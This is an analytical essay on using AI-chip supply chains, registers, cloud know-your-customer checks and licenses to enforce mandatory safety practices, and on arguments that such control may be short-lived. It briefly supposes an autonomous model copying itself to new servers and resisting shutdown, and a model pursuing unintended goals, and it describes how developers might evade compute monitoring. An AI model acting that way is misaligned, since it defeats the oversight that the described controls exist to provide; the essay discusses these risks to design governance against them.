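# Compute Chokepoints as the Enforcement Backbone for Mandatory AI Safety Practices

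## Compute, its suppliers, and the cost of safety

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" refers to the computing power used to train or run AI models, and to the chips that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments already fund chip production at home, restrict exports of computing hardware to competing countries, and subsidize access for people outside the big technology companies. Under a more ambitious proposal, developers could have large amounts of compute only if they followed certain safety practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

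Hardware is appealing as a point of control largely because the alternatives are so hard to control. Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and people who can put them together. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone with a copy can make another almost for free. Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and install, and very few companies can make the ones that matter for advanced AI.

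### The alignment tax

People in the field call the cost of safety work to a developer the alignment tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of building an aligned AI (roughly, one that reliably does what people want) rather than an unaligned one. The computer scientist Paul Christiano used the phrase in a 2019 talk, the earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

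Safety can make an AI system less competitive in three ways, which *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls performance, cost and date. A safe system may be worse at its tasks than a rival, more expensive to build or run, or later to arrive. A model that refuses dangerous requests will usually refuse some harmless ones too, which makes it a slightly worse product. Extra test runs and human graders cost money, and a month of testing before release delays the model while competitors sell theirs.

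Delay is probably the easiest of these to quantify. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. At that rate, the largest training runs grow by about half every three months (5^(1/4) ≈ 1.5). A developer that holds back a finished model for three months of testing may therefore release it against rival models trained with about 1.5 times the compute. This overstates the disadvantage if the developer trains its next model while testing the last one.

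Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but only one pays for safety testing. The other releases first, wins customers and investors, and spends the money on a larger training run. The careful developer can then drop its tests to catch up or keep them and fall behind, and in either case the most capable models are released without safety testing.

Christiano's two responses, according to LessWrong's *Alignment tax*, are to get companies and governments to pay the tax or to do research that lowers it. A mandatory rule belongs with the first, and how much it has to change developers' behavior depends on the size of the tax. If the tax were zero, developers would adopt the safe design without a rule. If alignment removed all of a system's performance, which the entry calls "Max Tax", a safety rule would amount to a ban. The entry expects the tax to fall between these extremes. Compulsion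 is most useful there, because developers could bear the tax but each would rather not be the only one doing so.

A safety rule removes the competitive disadvantage of safety work only among the developers it covers. If it binds four of the five leading companies, the fifth gets a head start, and the other four have a good argument for repeal. The rule therefore has to cover at least every frontier developer, meaning every developer that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A university laboratory whose models are a thousand times smaller can skip the tests without taking customers from these companies. It might still build something dangerous one day, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, but that risk is separate from the problem of competition.

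### Training, inference and FLOP

AI models use compute for training and inference. In training, a program passes large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, as Sastry and colleagues note, but a developer can run many copies of the model afterwards.

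The unit for both is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), a standard approximation is

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

and about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token at inference. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP to train. Each token it processes later takes about 2 × 10^12, so inference catches up with training after some 50 trillion tokens. That sounds like a lot, but a service with a billion daily users and a thousand tokens for each would get there in 50 days. The practical difference for a regulator is that a training run is one enormous job, usually on thousands of chips that sit close together and exchange data constantly,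 while inference breaks up into small jobs that can run almost anywhere. The same chips can do both.

To turn FLOP into chips, take Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It peaks near 10^15 FLOP per second. No training run sustains the peak, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and 40% utilization is a reasonable working figure. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one H100 delivers

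$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 of them for 90 days. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the average that Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives from Nvidia's own sales figures, that is $800 million before anyone pays for servers, networking or a building. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts and a data center draws about twice as much as its chips, which makes around 45 megawatts in all. A patient developer can get by with less hardware: about 8,000 H100s would do the same work in a year.

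The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, equivalent to running 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, and if the fivefold annual growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 are several times bigger.

Different chips can be counted in a single unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so 14,000 of them roughly match 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification. Also, the 10^15 figure for the H100 assumes 16-bit numbers, and the peak roughly doubles at 8 bits. Epoch AI believes major laboratories now train with 8-bit formats,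 so for a developer with good engineers, the estimate of 32,000 is more likely too high than too low.

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A 10^26 FLOP run would occupy about one in 600 of them for three months.

### From chip design to data center

**Chip design.** Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5% of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Its figures work out to about 22% for Google, 5% each for AMD and Amazon, and 3% for China's Huawei. Some sources give Nvidia a higher share. Gizmodo, for example, leaves only 10% of the market to other companies, but it counts only GPUs,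 the type of chip Nvidia sells, and excludes Google's and Amazon's custom chips.

Chip design looks like the easiest stage to enter. Google designs the architecture of its TPU chips and pays Broadcom, another chip designer, to handle the physical design and place the manufacturing orders. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. Nvidia's gross margin of around 75% gives any large customer a reason to develop its own chips too. A newcomer still needs software that lets existing AI programs run on its chip, as well as manufacturing capacity, much of which Nvidia reserved early, as the market researcher TrendForce observes in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain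 Arms Race*. But a regulator who wanted to work through chip designers would already have to deal with several companies, and probably more each year.

**Lithography machines.** Lithography prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026) explains that ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. Chipmakers use them for the leading generations of chips, which the industry labels 7, 5 and 3 nanometers.

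Each machine makes its light by vaporizing droplets of tin with lasers 50,000 times a second, and that difficulty helps explain why no other company sells one. ASML also relies on specialists that would be hard to replace. It can raise output only gradually because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and annual research and development spending of €4.7 billion. A competitor would have to reproduce much of that supplier network as well as the machine. ASML sold only 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025, few enough for a government to track each one.

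**Fabrication.** TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. It has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older processes, was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

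Money explains part of this lead. TSMC planned $56 billion of capital spending for 2026, against the $40 billion that analysts expected from Samsung. Experience explains the rest, because manufacturers learn to get a high proportion of working chips from each wafer mainly by making many wafers. TSMC's lead is less secure than ASML's, though. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation, 2-nanometer, to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. Those chips were laptop and phone processors, so they show that TSMC has competitors at the leading edge, but not that either company could replace it for AI chips at volume.

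Fabrication is also poorly suited to a rule about AI. The four big US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. A limit on wafers regardless of use would mostly affect products unrelated to frontier AI.

AI chips need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung had 15% a year earlier, so market share can shift quickly among them, but no fourth company appears in the figures.

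Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calculates that memory made up about two-thirds of the four US designers' spending on chip components by late 2025. All three memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even the EUV machines for them, which suggests that money alone doesn't increase supply quickly. Memory is a chokepoint because it has so few suppliers that governments can control who gets it by controlling them, and governments have already done this. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls effectively closed that market.

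**Packaging.** The processor and its memory must then be joined into one component. TSMC does this with its own process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense, short wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections into the space. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. Another of its estimates, which covers the period after TSMC expanded, puts their share at 80–85%.

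Unlike wafers, CoWoS capacity goes almost entirely to AI, so a rule at this stage would touch few other products. This stage also has the clearest record of rapid growth. By the benchmarks Epoch AI uses, TSMC went from at most 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to at least 65,000 two years later. TrendForce reports that the shortage has continued despite this growth and has spread to packaging equipment and materials.

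**Data centers.** The finished chips go into data centers, which need a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. By November 2026 the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Few companies can raise that much money and find that much power. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

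Different suppliers can help enforce safety rules in different ways. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers can limit how many AI chips exist and which companies receive them, but they cannot see what anyone trains. A cloud company can see which customer has booked 32,000 chips for three months, and it can switch those chips off. For a mandatory safety rule to reach every competitor, regulators would need to use compute to find every frontier developer, including any that wants to stay hidden, and to keep any developer that refuses the safety practices from getting the compute it needs.

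## The case for enforcing safety through compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, make the best-known argument that governments can use compute both to identify frontier developers and to restrain them. They start from the leading models' dependence on compute. Training compute has grown much faster than the computing power a dollar buys, which took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on chips. Developers spent more because a language model's error at predicting the next word falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. As long as this pattern holds, no developer can reach the frontier without a very large number of chips, so a government that controls who gets the chips has leverage over every frontier developer.

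### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other inputs to AI, and the finished model on four properties, relying on judgment rather than measurement.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
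| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Detectability means that an outsider can find out that something exists and where it is. A large training cluster (a group of chips wired together to work as one) can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of US homes. Its building can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection. A researcher who thinks of a better training algorithm leaves no such trace. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant. Even after finding the building, a government needs the owner's records to know what the chips are doing.

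Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two developers also can't use the same computing power at the same time. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Quantifiability matters because regulators need a number to write into a rule. A regulator can calculate a developer's compute from the number and type of its chips. The law can then set a threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, and a developer can work out in advance whether a planned training run will cross it. Nobody can set a threshold like this for talent, because citation counts, one obvious measure of a researcher, vary by field and favor older people.

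Concentration of the supply chain makes the other properties easier to use. If a few companies sell nearly all the chips, a government can identify the buyers from those companies' sales records, and a buyer they refuse has almost no other supplier. Concentration also depends more than the other properties on the state of the market, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and it is already weaker in chip design than in lithography or fabrication.

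### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Governments could use these properties in three ways, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and roughly how capable their models could be. Without it, a government may first hear of a new model when its developer announces it.

Allocation means steering compute toward some projects and away from others. A government might subsidize compute for defensive work, such as cybersecurity tools, so that defenses are ready before the attacks come. A more drastic option is a compute reserve, in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then sell or rent them out at whatever pace they thought society could handle. Sastry and colleagues call allocation a blunt tool because it relies on knowing in advance which users will do good or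 harm.

Enforcement means preventing or responding to rule violations. Some proposals, which Sastry and colleagues describe as highly speculative, would build limits into the chips themselves. Another proposal needs no new hardware: cloud companies would provide large amounts of compute only to customers who complied with safety rules, and could cut off those who stopped complying. Regulators would make these decisions, because cloud companies make money by granting access.

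Governments regulate most products only when they are sold and used. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why this would be inadequate for the most dangerous models. First, a single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, so if the model is leaked or stolen, the government has little chance of finding every copy. Second, some harms don't depend on wide release. One user could get a pathogen design from a model and pass it on, and a model that pursues goals its developer never intended could do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Fines and lawsuits are a poor remedy for harm on that scale because no company could pay for it. A government can intervene most easily during training, because the developer still needs thousands of chips in one place at that stage.

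### From chip register to license

Together, the main proposals form an enforcement scheme that starts with tracking chips and ends with taking compute away, but no single proposal contains all of it. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which measures, if any, would be desirable.

Enforcement begins with a register of advanced chips. Each chip gets an identifier, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list now looks too short because it omits AMD and SpaceX, which runs the largest data center. Nvidia would report its sales to SpaceX, but nobody would report it if SpaceX resold the chips.

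The register could leave ordinary computers alone. In 2022, data-center AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips by number and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. (They take up a larger share of wafers, because each one is so big.)

Belfield would hold the last recorded owner of a missing chip responsible, which gives every company in the chain a reason to check its buyers. Auditors could also inspect chips at random. Suppose the register lists 20 million chips and someone has diverted 32,000 of them, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. An auditor who tries to locate 2,000 randomly chosen chips has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9984^2000). The auditor would still have to investigate, because a single missing chip might only have broken without anyone recording it.

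*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes adapting banking's know-your-customer rules for cloud providers. Before a customer's total use crosses a compute threshold, the provider would have to identify the customer by collecting proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would also ask what the compute is for, check the names against government lists, and keep records. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade, and banks mostly ignored them. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Cloud providers would probably also need the threat of penalties to comply.

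Developers would also notify the government of any training run above the threshold before starting it, and the cloud provider would report the same run from its own records. The regulator could then compare the two reports. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observe in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report their largest runs but specified no way to verify the reports.

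A license then turns reporting into a safety requirement. Belfield describes what its conditions might become over time:

- Before training, the developer submits a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant does.
- The developer protects the model from theft to a set standard.
- Auditors receive usage reports from the largest data centers and may inspect them.
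- Independent evaluators test the model during and after training, and the regulator decides whether the developer may release it.

A cloud provider would withhold the chips until the developer proved that it had the necessary license. Egan and Heim would have the provider also confirm compliance with safety rules during the identity check. The provider would only have to check that the license is valid and covers the amount of compute ordered, without judging safety itself.

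If the developer then breaks the conditions, the provider cuts it off. Heim and colleagues list milder responses too, such as stopping one job, reducing the number of chips or slowing access while the regulator investigates. They rate closing an account as highly feasible, since providers already do it for other reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats that rating but notes that a customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and that a developer that owns its chips has no provider to cut it off.

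Ownership is a big problem for the scheme, because five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute and some of them are frontier developers themselves. Heim and colleagues would treat internal use as a sale, so Google's data-center business would have to check Google's AI researchers. They recognize that both sides of such a company gain from false reports, and they propose outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and perhaps licenses for the providers. Belfield would attach the condition to chip purchases instead. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a developer that can't buy the next generation falls behind. But it keeps the chips it has, so this punishment works much more slowly than closing a cloud account.

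### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip, so they already know how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives an upper limit on the customer's FLOP. Egan and Heim stress that this requires no access to the customer's code or data.

Providers also monitor electricity use and network traffic to keep their equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. These measurements can help distinguish training from inference. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains that a cluster serving users constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. It cites a classifier that used technical data from more than 3,000 jobs to identify, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model types was running. Heim and colleagues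 doubt that this result would carry over to commercial data centers, where software and hardware vary more. They also note that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

Compute providers normally cannot see a developer's code, training data or model. They can tell a regulator how much compute the developer used, and probably whether it was used for training, but not whether the developer ran a particular safety test or what the result was. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip to prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest, could eventually make such checks possible. Until then, someone else has to check the safety practices, and the provider mainly helps by threatening to cut off the developer's compute.

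### A request for 50,000 chips

Suppose the law requires a license above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer asks a cloud provider for 50,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilization, that is about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips alone would cost about $1.25 billion to buy.

| Stage | Who learns what | Where a condition could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The regulator knows from the register that the provider owns the chips. | The provider may buy chips in bulk only if it agrees to check its customers. |
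| Order | The provider learns how many chips the developer wants, how it wants them networked, and for how long. | The provider may not sign a contract this large without an identity check. |
| Identity check | The provider learns who owns and runs the developer and what it plans to do. The regulator hears about customers that fit a high-risk profile. | The provider turns away prohibited customers. |
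| License | The regulator learns the size of the run, the capabilities the developer expects, its security measures and its plans for testing. The provider learns that the license exists. | The provider turns on the chips only when the developer has a license. |
| Training | The provider sees chip-hours, power use and network traffic, and reports the compute used. | The provider stops the job if it exceeds the license or the regulator finds a breach. |
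| Release | The regulator and independent evaluators learn the test results. | Providers may host the model at scale only with the regulator's approval. |

The provider can estimate from the order whether a customer might cross the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a customer who orders that much might well cross it. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, a provider that waited for measured use to reach the threshold would wait until day 58, when almost two-thirds of the training would be done. Egan and Heim therefore want customers to go through the check before they reach the threshold.

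The developer could try to avoid the license by saying it wants the chips for inference. The provider would see 50,000 chips working steadily with very little internet traffic, and could ask why. Or the developer could train for 45 days with one provider, then move the half-trained model to another to finish. Each provider would count about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest watching the rate of compute use as well as the total, since 50,000 chips running at once look like frontier training however long the contract lasts. Confirming the evasion would require information from both providers, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other.

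Cutting a developer off during training may come too late, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. If the regulator discovers a breach when training is almost nine-tenths complete, the provider can stop the job, but the developer may already have downloaded a recent copy. Refusing the chips at the start leaves the developer without a trained model, so the license is a much stronger tool than the shutdown.

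### The comparison with nuclear controls

Supporters of compute governance often compare it with nuclear controls, in which governments manage a dangerous technology by tracking its physical ingredients. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and sets safeguards for them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that don't comply with those safeguards. Belfield proposes similar arrangements for AI, with an international agency to set and monitor standards for frontier training and an agreement to export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that meet those standards.

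Belfield compares the number of suppliers in the AI chip supply chain with the number for goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Those goods have both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses, and each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many stages of the AI chip supply chain have between one and three companies, and Belfield says several have only one.

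The comparison is fair if the goal is to limit the total supply of chips, since a single bottleneck such as ASML is enough for that. It is less helpful for tracking who has the chips, which depends on how many companies sell, resell and rent them out. Far more companies do that than make EUV machines.

Enriching uranium and training a frontier model both take expensive equipment, a lot of electricity and a large site. In both cases, inspectors can record who makes the important items, where they go and how their owners use them. Sastry and colleagues compare an AI chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data center to an enrichment plant. In this comparison, the data that passes through the chips corresponds to the uranium.

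But uranium is radioactive, which helps border guards find it and inspectors check what a plant has been doing, while chips emit no such signal. Enriched uranium also has a fairly narrow set of uses, whereas the same powerful model might write software for a hospital or for a criminal. And physics largely fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability.

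The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest for the finished product. Someone who steals a nuclear weapon design still needs uranium, but someone who steals a trained model can run it on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible by pointing out that training is physical. This is correct, but it only supports controls on training. Sastry and colleagues conclude that the release of model weights (the trained parameters) seriously threatens any system of compute controls, and that governments need safeguards in place before dangerous models become widely available.

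Critics also object on political grounds that the main powers agreed in 1957 that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but have no comparable agreement about AI. Belfield replies that government tests of new models will provide the evidence for one. Perhaps they will, but nuclear controls were slow even with agreement. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

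### Spreading the alignment tax

If every frontier developer has to do the same three months of safety tests to get its next 50,000 chips, they all lose the same amount of time and none gains on the others. The alignment tax still exists, because customers wait longer and developers pay for the tests, but it falls on all competitors. Sastry and colleagues apply the same reasoning to slowing AI development, arguing that competitors may not match one company's pause but that a rule binding everyone would solve this problem.

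A law with ordinary fines could impose the same tests, but a developer might decide to break it and pay. If three months' lead is worth $1 billion and the fine is $100 million, breaking the rule is profitable. A developer that loses access to compute can't train its next model, so a lead on the current one is unlikely to be worth breaking the rule.

The same rules can burden smaller developers more, though. A safety assessment that costs $20 million adds 2% to a $1 billion training run and 20% to a $100 million one. A high threshold helps by exempting small developers, and Belfield expects the costs to be a small fraction of what the remaining companies spend on development.

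The tax also has to apply across borders. Otherwise a country could become what Belfield calls a "compute haven" and attract developers by offering chips without safety conditions. Belfield argues that chip-producing countries would have no reason to supply a haven that undercut their own rules. He means the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which already cooperate on export controls. Sastry and colleagues are less confident that a rule could bind rival blocs. The export controls in force when Belfield wrote denied advanced chips to China whatever its safety rules, so a Chinese developer could not gain access by adopting better practices. The agreement he proposes would at least make that possible, provided that inspectors could verify compliance.

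## The case that compute control works only for a limited time

Controls on chips could work well today but fail later, because chips can spread and better algorithms can reduce the number a dangerous model needs. Barnett (2026) develops this argument in the most detail in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers warn that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. He thinks governments that came to see frontier development as unacceptably risky could still restrict it if they prepared soon, but that they may lose the ability before they decide to use it.

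### Why controls have to act before training

Like Sastry and colleagues, Barnett thinks governments can control the training of a model far more easily than its use. He estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run it.

Governments couldn't rely on having a dangerous model deleted after training, either. By then copies exist on many chips and in the developer's saved checkpoints. The largest open-weight models (which anyone can download) take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Even a developer that deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

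He defines "catastrophically dangerous" very broadly, to include any model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially help to build another model that could, and any model that someone could modify to do either. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, report that engineers at some frontier laboratories say AI already writes most of the code for the next generation of models. Anyone who considers that substantial help would have to conclude that the best time to act has already passed.

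### The treaty behind the argument

Barnett takes his controls from a draft treaty by colleagues at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP, because governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

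These caps only work if governments know where the chips are. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored sites. At 50% utilization and with 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so it would be hard to break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Finding every larger cluster would also be hard. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

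The 16-chip limit also gives little protection against a dangerous model that already exists, because 16 H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Finally, the treaty would restrict research into better general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think a compute cap would fail without it. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could do that in a week.

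### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make such a regime much harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each would be, based on judgment rather than measurement.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | Subverted chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
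| Eroded training thresholds | | Distributed training; failed research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models | | | Development of a dangerous model; its release; release of autonomous models |
| Lost political feasibility | AI companies' influence; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | |

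**Hardware.** How well compute control works depends on the absolute number of chips that governments can't find. Even if they could account for 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 200,000 would be enough for six simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Barnett expects new chips to be easier to track than those already sold, as long as few factories can make chips.

If a developer finds a way to fool the sensors, governments can still recover because the chips are in a known building. They can demand full access to the jobs that run there. As a last resort, they can switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. This would be expensive, because the chips could no longer run permitted models either.

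Algorithmic progress makes compute thresholds less effective. A better training method is often simple enough to explain in a few pages, and once researchers everywhere know it, no government can take it back. It also works on chips that people already own. Regulators can lower the threshold in response, but they then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. A cap on training compute also doesn't count inference scaling, which improves a model's answers by letting it compute for longer.

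Distributed training methods are also knowledge, yet Barnett rates them only as difficult to reverse, possibly because governments have more ways to respond, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

**Dangerous models.** Barnett rates all three developments in this group as almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't verify that every copy of a model has been deleted. An autonomous model that could copy itself to new servers would be even worse, since it might resist attempts to shut it down.

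**Politics.** Voters and businesses may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against limits, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centers. Leaders can change their minds about inspections and enforcement, which is probably why most of these ratings are milder. Barnett thinks a war between the United States and China would be much harder to recover from.

A reversible failure can still have permanent results. In Barnett's matrix of causes, eight of the other fourteen developments, including subverted monitoring, can lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model. If a developer fools the monitors for three months and trains such a model, repairing the monitoring will not remove the model.

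### What a safety rule would need

A government might want to require developers to use certain safety techniques without halting AI development. Barnett argues that steering or slowing it takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, because a government can't enforce rules on training runs it doesn't know about. Legal liability, or a duty to report the results of companies' own safety frameworks, would need much less monitoring but give less assurance.

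He is right that the compute-based licensing scheme also needs a chip register, tracked production and some monitoring of large runs. But it needs them only for much larger clusters, which makes the job easier. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take more than three years to cross it, even at 50% utilization and with 8-bit arithmetic, so regulators could leave clusters of that size alone. They also wouldn't need to ban research at the outset, since the rule would apply to whoever trains the largest models and wouldn't try to stop those models from improving.

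Barnett expects almost any sustained restraint to require international verification, because a country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. This argument is more convincing for a halt than for a testing rule. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause. If US law instead delayed every release by three months for testing, while developers trained their next models, the lead would shrink once by three months and then stay the same. If the six-month estimate is right, the United States could impose the rule alone and still be ahead.

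Verifying the safety practices themselves is a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an ideal agreement might permit development on the basis of a safety case, the structured argument that Belfield's license would require. They mostly analyze limits on training compute instead, because AI safety is still too poorly understood to work out how inspectors would check a safety case.

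### Acting without a warning sign

Barnett admits that no known indicator marks the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a developer trains a new model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early because clear signals may arrive too late.

Ignorance alone doesn't support that conclusion. Let *p* be the chance that waiting another year loses the option for good, *V* the value of keeping the option, and *c* the cost of acting a year sooner. Acting now is worthwhile if

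$$p \times V > c$$
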